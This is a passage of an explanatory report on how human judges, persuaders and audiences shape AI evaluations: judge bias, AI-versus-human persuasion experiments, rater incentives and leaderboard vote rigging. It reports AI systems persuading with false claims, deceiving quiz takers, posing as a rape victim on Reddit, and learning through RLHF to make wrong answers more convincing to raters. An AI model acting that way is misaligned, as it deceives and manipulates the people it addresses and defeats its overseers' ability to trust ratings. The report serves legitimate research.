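The developer of the first judge could truthfully report that it agrees with humans 54% or 47% of the time, depending on who supplied the labels. When all the items are used instead of only the consistent ones, all three judges still lean towards the crowd, but the lean shrinks to between 2 and 4 points. Its size is uncertain, and for two of the judges it could be zero.

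The cause is also unclear. Jha first suspected that random errors in the human labels had weakened the agreement with experts. In that case, the most consistent judges should have leaned furthest towards the crowd, but they leaned the least. The models may instead have learned the crowd's taste from being trained on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha could not test this without information about the training data.

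Technical choices had larger effects than the choice of human pool. The judges reversed their verdict on 24% to 45% of items when the two answers swapped places. When the output format changed, one judge gave the same verdict as before on only 47% of items.

Bhat and colleagues also compared LLM judges with the advertising professionals and found only weak, inconsistent agreement between their rankings. Some of that disagreement may be due to how close the models were. The best model beat the worst only 61% of the time, so a second panel of professionals might not reproduce the first panel's ranking either.

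## How the choice of persuaders and audiences changes persuasion results

Arena voters know they are judging, whereas the audience in a persuasion study only reports its own opinions before and after a conversation. The result depends on both this audience and the human persuaders the AI is compared with.

### How researchers measure a change of mind

Comparing the two ratings is not enough, because people's answers drift even when nobody has argued with them. A computer therefore assigns participants at random to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control group that chats about something unrelated. Among people who start with the same opinion on a scale from 0 to 100,

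effect = average agreement after persuasion − average agreement after the unrelated chat

If people who start at 40 end up at 54 after persuasion and at 41 after the unrelated chat, the effect is 13 percentage points. This average doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Everyone may have moved 13 points, or a quarter may have moved 52 points and the rest not at all.

The AI's lead is its effect on the audience minus the human persuaders' effect. The lead shrinks when the human persuaders are better or when the audience is hard for anyone to persuade.

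In early studies, the human persuaders were mostly laypeople. Hackenburg and Ibrahim, who compared AI with political communication experts, note that earlier studies took their human messages from non-experts on crowdsourcing sites, and that such messages can be poor. Yet *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 that found AI only about as persuasive as humans on average. Those comparisons are now mainly of historical interest because newer models do much better in live conversation.

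### Five groups of human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. In the three experiments on attitudes, each conversation was about one of ten British policy proposals and typically lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell persuadees whether their partner was a person or an AI. They instructed the AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by providing information.

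The researchers recruited random laypeople through Prolific. To find better amateurs, they held a three-week tournament in which 1,154 Prolific workers had 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth. They also hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy proposals, and the other groups had to argue for the same ones.

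| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Practice conversations | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 13 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | none | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | about 5 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | about 25 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

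The AI was more persuasive than every human group, but its lead was 8.2 points over random laypeople and only 4.6 over elite debaters. The AI was about 1.6 times as persuasive as the elite debaters, but a study that tested only random laypeople would have found it 2.7 times as persuasive as humans.

The canvassers had the most professional experience and by far the highest hourly pay, yet they did no better than the tournament's best amateurs. Canvassers usually persuade people by speaking, and these canvassers got no practice with the chat platform, so their skill may not have carried over to written conversation. There were also only 19 of them, so the result is weak evidence about the profession.

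Practice and bonuses, as well as talent, probably contributed to the selected laypeople's success. Persuaders within a group differed little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If that figure also holds for ordinary Prolific workers, perfectly selecting the top tenth would raise the average by only about 1.2 points, whereas the selected laypeople beat the random ones by 2.5 points.

A group's average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect separately. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's. The method pulls individual estimates towards the group's average, because a random layperson held only about eight conversations. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would have produced about 16 if every persuader had been exactly as good as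 the AI. The results show no sign of an exceptional persuader, though ruling one out would take many more conversations per person.

### Coached debaters and a slower AI

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their conversations had moved the persuadee, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could be due to chance.

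The AI's lead shrank more after the debaters were coached than the table's drop from 4.6 to 4.1 points suggests. The 4.6 is based on the AI's overall average, while the 4.1 is based only on its results in the second experiment. The lead fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points if we compare the debaters with the AI's results in the same experiment, and from 4.6 to about 3.2 if we use the AI's overall average throughout.

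The researchers also tested the AI with its message length and speed limited to roughly match the debaters'. The debaters' messages had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI's had averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. Under the limits, the AI waited about 92 seconds and wrote 55 words per message. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a 95% interval of about 1.7 points either way.

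Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from throughput, the amount of text it can produce in a given time. They think the text persuades mainly through the number of factual claims it contains. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. When the AI was restricted, persuadees' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned also fell more than their ratings of enjoyment.

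This is good evidence that throughput matters, but the number of claims does not fully explain the results. The coached debaters' reported improvement implies that they made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as the restricted AI, which made 12. Either each of their claims was more persuasive, or something other than the number of claims also matters. The researchers also did not assign the number of claims at random, so persuaders who made more claims may have differed in other ways.

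The experiment's rules also limited how much the humans could write. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. The experiment therefore compared AI with people who composed every message from scratch. A campaign worker with prepared answers could send much more, which might narrow the gap just as slowing down the AI did.

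### Donations and lasting effects

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can say they agree with a policy without giving up any money. The people being persuaded each had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The AI competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, people gave about 7p more after talking to a canvasser and 21p more after talking to the AI.

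The AI was therefore about three times as effective, though the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from about 2p to 12p. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) objects that gifts of less than a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. Canvassers normally ask for much larger sums, and people are likely to think harder about those.

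In September 2026, 2,782 people from the attitude experiments rated the policies again, most of them about ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. It shrank more over those months than it did when champion debaters replaced random laypeople. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

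### Which audiences move most

To see whether the AI's lead depended on the audience, the researchers divided persuadees by 14 characteristics, including demographics and politics, into 49 overlapping subgroups, such as an age band or a party's supporters. The AI led significantly in 45 of them, by 3.3 to 9.0 points.

After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, only two audience characteristics reliably changed the AI's lead. The lead was 1.6 points smaller among people who knew more about the issue, and five points smaller among people at the 75th percentile of initial agreement than among those at the 25th. That five-point difference is larger than the 3.6-point difference between the AI's lead over random laypeople and its lead over elite debaters. A study with an audience of mild supporters could therefore make laypeople look almost as competitive as elite debaters.

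Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

Other research suggests that knowledge protects people from AI persuasion to some extent. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people ranked stocks and then read an AI's argument for a different ranking. Those who rated their own expertise highly moved less towards the AI's ranking, even though they expressed more moral trust in the AI. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) suggests that summaries have the most influence on unfamiliar topics. Both findings concern only AI persuasion, so they don't show whether experts would also resist a human persuader. If they would, the AI's lead over human persuaders might stay the same.

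People who already support a cause can be more responsive than others when the goal is action instead of agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The increase in signatures came mostly from people who already supported the petition, while attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported it.

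The strategies that changed attitudes most were also not reliably the ones that produced the most signatures, although eight strategies are too few to rule out a moderate link. Providing information about the issue, for example, was among the most effective ways to change attitudes but the least effective of the eight for getting signatures. An AI could therefore look weak in a test of supporters' attitudes even if it would be good at getting those same people to act. The petition experiments had no human persuaders, so they can't show whether the AI's lead over humans follows the same pattern.

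### Whether audiences notice mistakes

Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that persuadees discounted false claims, although discounting would limit what an AI could gain by making more of them. They used an automated system to check the claims in each conversation. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly persuadees felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were linked as strongly as accurate ones to persuadees' feeling that they had learned a lot. Errors by the automated checker would weaken any correlation, but they probably can't explain why the first one was so close to zero.

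An AI that tries to use more facts may get more of them wrong. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 60% when instructed to persuade with facts instead of tactics such as storytelling.

People can learn to distrust an unreliable AI if somebody tells them when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants puzzles about physics, logic and probability, then let them discuss five with an advisor. The advisor argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. An AI that was always wrong persuaded participants 21% of the time when they learned the correct answer after each discussion, and 48% of the time when they didn't.

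Another of their experiments compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants. Over all five discussions, the AI persuaded people 83% of the time and the humans 65%. The last discussion shows how much the audience's experience mattered:

| Advisor's record in the first four discussions | AI persuades | Human persuades | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 90% | 51% | 39 points |
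| Right half the time | 55% | 45% | 10 points |

Each figure is based on only 53 to 77 discussions, so the 10-point lead could be due to chance. The AI and the human advisors were equally capable in both rows, so the difference comes from what the audience had seen. People apparently gave the AI much more credit for being right than they gave another person, possibly because the human advisors often couldn't explain even a correct answer well. When arguing for the correct answer, the humans made false statements in 35% of discussions, compared with about 5% for the AI.

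Political arguments rarely have answers that can be checked, so voters seldom get the feedback that made participants more careful. Audiences in the main persuasion experiments also had no track record by which to judge their partners, since most people talked to an anonymous partner once per topic.

Jones and colleagues also found that people who scored high on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard, were the best at resisting persuasion. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

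### Warning the audience

Audiences can also become harder to persuade if they are warned beforehand. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning that language models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. The two experiments included 3,208 Americans. Participants then discussed a political topic with an AI that tried to change their minds.

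The warning reduced the change in attitudes by an estimated 48%, with a 95% interval of 37% to 59%. It had no significant effect on general trust in AI. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the AI would argue for, but this made no clear difference.

The estimate of "about half" is less certain than its interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the change by 2.1 points. Attitudes moved by 8.4 points on average without the warning, so this was a reduction of only a quarter. The two calculations weight topics differently, and the 8.4 is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3. Some of the 8.4 points may also be ordinary drift between two ratings, which could look like persuasion because the AI usually argued against the person's first answer. In that case, the warning removed a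 larger share of the real persuasion.

Neither experiment included human persuaders, so nobody knows how a warning would change the AI's lead over them. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's average effect was about 12.9 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters before coaching. By a rough calculation, a warning that halved the AI's effect would reduce it to about 6.5 points, below the debaters' effect, while a warning that cut it by a quarter would leave it at 9.7, still above theirs. This assumes that the warning would work equally well with other models and topics and would not also make people more suspicious of the human persuaders.

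DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tried to make the AI look like a political opponent. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before ChatGPT tried to change each person's mind in three exchanges, some participants read that its training data favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version added facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with a leading politician from that party.

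The strong message reduced persuasion by 28% and the milder one by 23%. With the strong message, the share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. Those who saw it wrote more and argued back more, which suggests that people can resist an AI by engaging with it rather than ignoring it. The effect did not depend on how much participants said they knew about the topic or had trusted AI beforehand.

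Some participants read only that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and this had almost no effect. Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked, perhaps because it described a deliberate attempt to persuade and not just a flaw. The wording may not fully explain the difference, because the experiments also used different topics, and participants in only one experiment started with a view that economists consider mistaken.

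Some reasons for suspicion don't make an AI less persuasive. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) found no such dependence, although its researchers had expected people to resist a model they thought came from a rival country. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. People seem to become much more careful when they learn that an AI is trying to influence them or favours their opponents than when they learn only that it is an AI.

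Longer training may also help. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), some participants played a language model and worked through the stages of its training, while others watched a video about the history of AI. Both groups then met an AI that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money from them without giving a cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower in the role-play group. If half the people would otherwise have been persuaded, that would reduce the share to about 37%. The study had only 274 participants, so the true reduction could be close to zero.

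### Grading an argument or being moved by it

Some studies ask people to grade arguments instead of measuring whether the arguments change their minds. In *This House Debates AI*, five raters judged each of 100 debates between Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters. The model won 51.2% of the time, close to a draw, and ranked sixth out of 21, whereas the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments clearly beat human debaters. The difference may come mostly from the models, since Llama was older. But the choice of measure may also matter, because people's ratings of an argument don't always match how much it persuades them. For example, a rater may admire a well-organised speech without changing sides.

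Linch describes a similar contrast on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the forum, and their ratings placed it at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers from Zurich later used GPT-4o to post on the forum itself without telling its users, and it reached about the 98th percentile for how often it changed people's minds. Winning over real users may have been easier than impressing the contractors. The AI accounts also posed as people such as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, so the two tests differed in more than their audiences.

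### People who would not sign up

Participants in persuasion studies are paid for their attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is the hard part of persuasion outside a study. Tadepalli gives an example from the 2026 American midterm elections, in which one campaign said that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its AI text messages. If each person who replied moved by 12.9 points and no one else moved, the average opinion among all targeted voters would shift by about 0.2 points.

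Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for most of the AI-generated advertising in those elections and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence about conversational AI because the spending went to advertisements and many other things affect an election.

Low response rates limit what an AI can achieve, but they don't show that people are better persuaders, since a human texting the same list might have got just as few replies. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Linch nevertheless places AI's overall persuasive ability between that of a median person and a median professional, mainly because its visible effects on the world seem so small. Linch's definition of persuasion also includes building relationships and attracting mass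 attention, which a 14-minute chat hardly tests. So an AI could beat professionals at changing a stranger's mind in text and still be worse at the job as a whole.

The persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were all strangers to their audience. Messages from friends can be unusually effective, and a patient may trust a doctor more than they would any anonymous chat partner.

The results may also differ for speech, which takes away much of the AI's advantage in typing speed. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes live political phone calls between AI and 4,300 American adults. Whether the AI sounded male or female did not meaningfully affect how persuasive it was. This compares one AI voice with another, so it doesn't show how persuasive human callers would be. Hackenburg and colleagues mention earlier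 studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, which suggests that a face and a voice alone may not help human persuaders much.

Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better than the groups tested so far. To match an unrestricted AI in text, they would have to beat the coached debaters by about four points, which is almost as large as the coached debaters' lead over random laypeople.

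## How pay, stakes and effort change what judges do

In the persuasion experiments, every conversation affected the debaters' pay. Hackenburg and colleagues paid them £15 multiplied by their effect relative to the AI's, so a debater who matched the AI would have earned £15. Their audience had nothing to gain from holding one opinion rather than another. Incentives like these can change how hard people try, whatever their skill.

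### What different incentives reward

A fixed payment per item rewards speed. For *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, $0.20 to rate a story of up to 150 words on four qualities. One worker rushed, averaging 22 seconds per story, which comes to about $33 an hour. A worker who took 70 seconds would have earned about $10 an hour. English teachers who did the same job for a fixed fee earned about $20 an hour, less than the worker who rushed.

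Bonuses for accuracy reward care, but researchers can offer them only when there is a correct answer, such as which text a person wrote. When judges have to say which poem is better, paying them to agree with the majority would reward guessing what other people like. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) paid about 500 Prolific respondents the equivalent of $12 an hour and raffled two $100 gift cards among those who answered correctly. The raffle added an average of 40 cents per respondent, a weak incentive to think harder. A larger bonus would also increase the incentive to look up the answer.

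Bonuses for beating the AI usually go to the human comparators. These bonuses encourage them to practise and prepare, but also to do anything else that raises their scores, including making false claims if nobody penalises it.

Unpaid judges have no reason to rush, and they can leave when they get bored. *STORIUM* (2020) collected ratings of AI-written passages from users of a storytelling website, who wanted usable text for their own stories, though some treated the system as a curiosity and built whole stories from its unedited output. Arena visitors probably also include both people who want usable output and people who are curious about the system.

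A judge may also want a particular system to win, and may vote for its answer even after reading both closely and deciding it is worse.

### A quiz with prizes for both sides

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, offered money to both the human persuaders and the quiz takers they tried to persuade. They recruited 1,242 Americans through Prolific in February 2025. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions on general knowledge or on events two weeks ahead. Some worked alone, and others chatted about each question with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers told the persuader to argue for the right answer on some questions, chosen at random, and for the wrong answer on the others. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

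Every participant got £5. Another £10 went to each of the 50 most persuasive of the 354 human persuaders, the 50 most accurate of the 708 quiz takers with a partner, and the 25 most accurate of the 180 quiz takers who worked alone.

| Quiz taker's partner | Followed truthful advice | Followed deceptive advice | Correct after truthful advice | Correct after deceptive advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
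| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human persuader | 85.1% | 35.4% | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Quiz takers who worked alone were right 70.2% of the time. (The columns don't match exactly because the researchers scored advice about future events against the recent trend, but scored accuracy against what happened.)

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders whether it was telling the truth or lying, but its lead was about three times as large when it was lying. Part of that difference is a ceiling effect, because people already knew many of the answers and truthful advice had less room to help. When Liu and colleagues dropped the easiest questions, Claude's lead in truthful persuasion was no longer statistically significant. In a follow-up, the model DeepSeek v3 beat the first study's human persuaders only at deception.

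Paying for correct answers makes this quiz a different test from an attitude survey. Someone who rates a policy can give way out of politeness, or hold out from stubbornness, without losing money. A quiz taker who does either on the wrong question loses a chance of £10, so following a partner who seems to know more is often sensible. Because the quiz has correct answers, researchers can also tell whether a partner helped or misled someone, which they can't do with a survey about tax policy. But hardly anybody has a personal stake in the name of Darwin's ship, so people may give up such beliefs more easily than political ones.

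When the right answer is known, d' can measure how well quiz takers told good advice from bad. With truthful advice as the signal, d' was about 1.3 for quiz takers with Claude and 1.4 for those with a human. Quiz takers were therefore almost as discerning with Claude, and most of Claude's advantage came from their greater readiness to follow its advice, whether it was truthful or deceptive. Averaged over both kinds of advice, quiz takers were right about 69% of the time with Claude and about 70% with a human, so neither group did better than people working alone.

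Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank as the quiz went on. The lead started at about 13 points and fell by roughly a point per question, mainly because people stopped following Claude's wrong answers. The human persuaders' success stayed level.

The prizes in Liu and colleagues' study were a weaker incentive than the word "incentivized" in its title suggests. A persuader had about a one in seven chance of winning £10, and a prize for the top performers does little to motivate someone who expects to finish in the middle. The human persuaders wrote an average of 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70. The humans had at most three minutes per question, so typing speed probably held them back too. The study had no comparison group on flat pay, so it can't show whether the prizes made anyone try harder.

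### Judges who barely read

Karpinska and colleagues measured effort by timing the gaps between a worker's submissions. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers whose median time per story was under 40 seconds. The worker who earned $33 an hour spent a median of 13 seconds per story. Mechanical Turk reported an average of 360 seconds for the same worker, because workers can accept several tasks at once and do them one after another. Similarly, in *STORIUM* the platform reported an average of ten minutes per task, but the median completion times showed that most paid workers had not read the story context.

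Stricter entry requirements made little difference. Karpinska and colleagues would have had to discard 35% of the ratings because they were done too quickly, even among workers with at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate. Employers rarely reject bad work, so nearly everyone has a high approval rate.

On one day, removing the hurried workers raised the average coherence rating for human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33 out of 5, close to the teachers' 4.38. Ratings of how well the stories fitted their prompts hardly changed.

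Some studies force judges to slow down. *Style Over Substance* (2023) made crowdworkers wait 20 seconds before they could choose between two answers, and Liu and colleagues required quiz takers to spend at least two minutes with a partner on each question. A forced wait prevents instant clicking, but people can spend it in another browser tab. Neither study compared different limits, so they don't show how much a longer minimum improves accuracy. Jones and Bergen compared time limits in their Turing tests, and tripling the length of the game helped Prolific interrogators only slightly, if at all.

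More time doesn't guarantee better judgment either. In Karpinska and colleagues' study, crowdworkers averaged 92 seconds on each story by GPT-2, an early language model, and teachers averaged 87, though idle time may inflate the crowdworkers' average. When judges saw one story at a time, only the teachers clearly rated GPT-2's stories below the human ones. The teachers slowed down when they moved from human stories to GPT-2's, which were harder to make sense of, while the crowdworkers sped up.

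Attention checks are questions that anyone who reads them will get right, such as an instruction to tick a certain box. They catch people who click at random, but passing one doesn't mean someone has thought about the main task. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) used such checks when 468 Prolific workers graded AI responses for how well they supported the user's control over their own decisions. Chance-corrected agreement between individual workers and the average of the others was only 0.32. The researchers suggest that workers may have lacked knowledge or spent too little time, but the checks can't show which. The workers may also have had different views of what supporting a user's control means, since the concept is contested.

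### Judges who hand the work to AI

Crowdworkers can now save effort by asking a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers did so when summarising research abstracts.

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that about 30% of crowd workers used AI to write summaries. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved that share. But workers asked not to use AI left more of the essential information out of their summaries.

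The choice of platform can matter far more than such measures. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, researchers ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025 and paid $1.25 on both. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using AI, a gap that pay can't explain. When the researchers disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using AI, and 29% gave poor answers such as "yes" to an open question.

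The suspected AI users took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, so screening out the fastest participants would not have removed them, though the difference in time could be due to chance. On a simple comprehension question, 67% of them answered correctly, compared with 91% of the others. A chatbot would have got it right, so they may have used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest.

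These people were answering surveys or writing summaries, not comparing AI systems, so the rates may not apply to judges. If judges did the same, some of the verdicts recorded as human would come from chatbots. Suppose people choose a certain model's answers 50% of the time and chatbots choose them 80% of the time. The model's win rate would be about 52% if chatbots gave 8% of the verdicts, and about 75% if they gave 84%.

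AI agents that fill in a whole survey by themselves are harder to catch than simple AI use. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that existing detectors easily spot simple use but do little better than chance against agents that imitate a complete respondent. They got better results by combining several traces of the agents' behaviour. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) warns that checks designed for inattentive people may no longer separate humans from machines. Some newer checks still do, and *Generative Gap Filling* cites a test in which 98% of Prolific respondents but only 17% of agents passed a video check.

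### Votes meant to move a ranking

A high rank on a public leaderboard brings publicity and customers, so some voters may have a motive to distort the rankings. Researchers have estimated how many dishonest votes it would take to do this by adding such votes to copies of real arena data.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that, on a simulated Chatbot Arena, about 700 votes would move the second-placed model to first, and about 3,100 would move the fifth-placed model to first. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that adding hundreds of new votes to a dataset of about 1.7 million votes could improve a model's rank.

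Such a small number of votes is enough because the leading models' scores are close together. If a model had won half of its 20,000 votes, 700 extra wins would raise its win rate to 51.7% and its score by about 12 points on the arena's scale.

Moving a model further up the leaderboard takes more votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller set of about 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models. Many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 added votes, and some gained 15 to 20 places with up to 10,000. Models near the top were harder to move, partly because they already had more votes.

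Manipulating a ranking takes more work than casting the votes. In the simulation that needed 700 votes, the attacker had to send about 45,000 prompts, or 65 for every useful vote, because the favoured model rarely came up. Defences that slow down or identify users therefore make manipulation considerably harder. Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users, and was adding logins and more bot tests. In January 2025 its operators knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. These defences work better against one person with many accounts than against many real people who each cast a few biased votes. A compulsory login may also put off casual visitors, which changes the pool of honest voters.

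### What higher pay can and cannot repair

Higher pay can help when judges have the knowledge to do the task but aren't paying attention. How much it can help depends on what they would achieve if they were. If inattentive judges guess between two options, then

accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × 50%

where a is the share of judgments that people make attentively and k is how often those judgments are right. Suppose 42% of judgments are guesses. If attentive judges are right 90% of the time, the pool as a whole scores 73%, and a bonus that made everyone attentive would add 17 points. If attentive judges are right only 55% of the time, the pool scores 53%, and the same bonus would add two.

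Russell and colleagues come close to showing the second case. They paid all readers the same amount per article, which came to about $15 to $30 an hour, and required explanations, which made skimming difficult. Even so, only the readers who often used AI for writing did much better than guessing. The others were nearly as confident, so a bonus might only have made them search harder for the wrong clues.

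None of the studies in this section randomly assigned judges from one pool to different rates of pay for the same task, which would measure the effect of pay directly. Russell and colleagues' articles would suit such an experiment because each has a known author. If non-experts offered a large bonus for accuracy still scored about 50%, lack of effort would be an unlikely explanation.

A better task can sometimes improve judgments when higher pay can't. When Karpinska and colleagues showed crowdworkers a human story and a GPT-2 story side by side, the workers rated the human one 0.79 points higher for relevance to the prompt. The gap was between 0.02 and 0.27 points when workers saw only one kind of story. The side-by-side task paid slightly less per story ($0.35 for two), so higher pay didn't cause the improvement. The teachers said they had needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard,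 whereas most crowdworkers rated only one or two.

Researchers can also spend money on different judges instead of on more effort from the same ones. Karpinska and colleagues collected three ratings for each of 200 stories, which cost $144 with crowdworkers, $187.50 with teachers they knew, and $262.50 with teachers hired through the freelance site Upwork. The Upwork teachers also rated the human stories clearly higher.

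## When models are trained to please their judges or know more than they do

Careless ratings do limited harm when researchers use them only to grade a finished system. But developers also train models on human ratings, and those models can learn the raters' mistakes.

### How ratings become training

The usual way to train a model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. People first rate a model's answers or choose between pairs of them. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much. Finally, the original model writes many answers, and the developers adjust it to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely.

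When the ratings are choices between pairs, reward models usually use the same Bradley–Terry formula as arenas, except that each answer gets its own strength. The reward model learns to reward whatever the preferred answers have in common. If raters prefer correct answers but also favor long ones, it will reward length too.

Training can therefore raise approval in two ways, which a simple formula separates:

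approval = c × t + (1 − c) × f

Here c is the share of answers that are correct, t is the share of correct answers that judges approve, and f is the share of wrong answers that they approve. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and judges approve 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Judges then approve 65% of all answers. If training only makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that f rises to 60%, overall approval rises to 75%.

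A test with judges like the original raters would show a ten-point improvement after training, even though the model is right no more often than before. Judges who could check the answers, and who approved only 10% of the wrong ones both times, would score the model at 50% before and after training. Recruiting new judges helps only if they don't share the original raters' weaknesses.

### What wins votes besides correctness

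Arena votes show some of the things a reward model could learn. For *What Wins a Vote?*, the researchers reconstructed each answer as it looked when the French voter chose, and added differences in presentation to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …))

Each d is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as the amount of bold text, and γ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. The formula also includes the strength of each AI model, so a feature's γ isn't high merely because the feature is common among good models.

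The table shows how the odds of winning change when one answer exceeds the other by one standard deviation on a feature. The last column converts those odds into a win rate for two otherwise evenly matched models.

| Feature | Change in odds of winning | Win rate in an even match |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headings | +6.8% | 51.6% |
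| Emoji | +3.3% | 50.8% |

These advantages are small in a single vote, but they add up for a model that formats every answer heavily. When the researchers adjusted the ranking for all the features, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. The arena's website makes a similar adjustment to the raw vote rankings, which in July 2026 moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th.

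Bold text raised a model's odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after a single exchange and by only 3.1% when they voted after several. People may rely on appearance when they have little else to judge by. But voters choose whether to continue, so those who do may be different kinds of people or have different questions.

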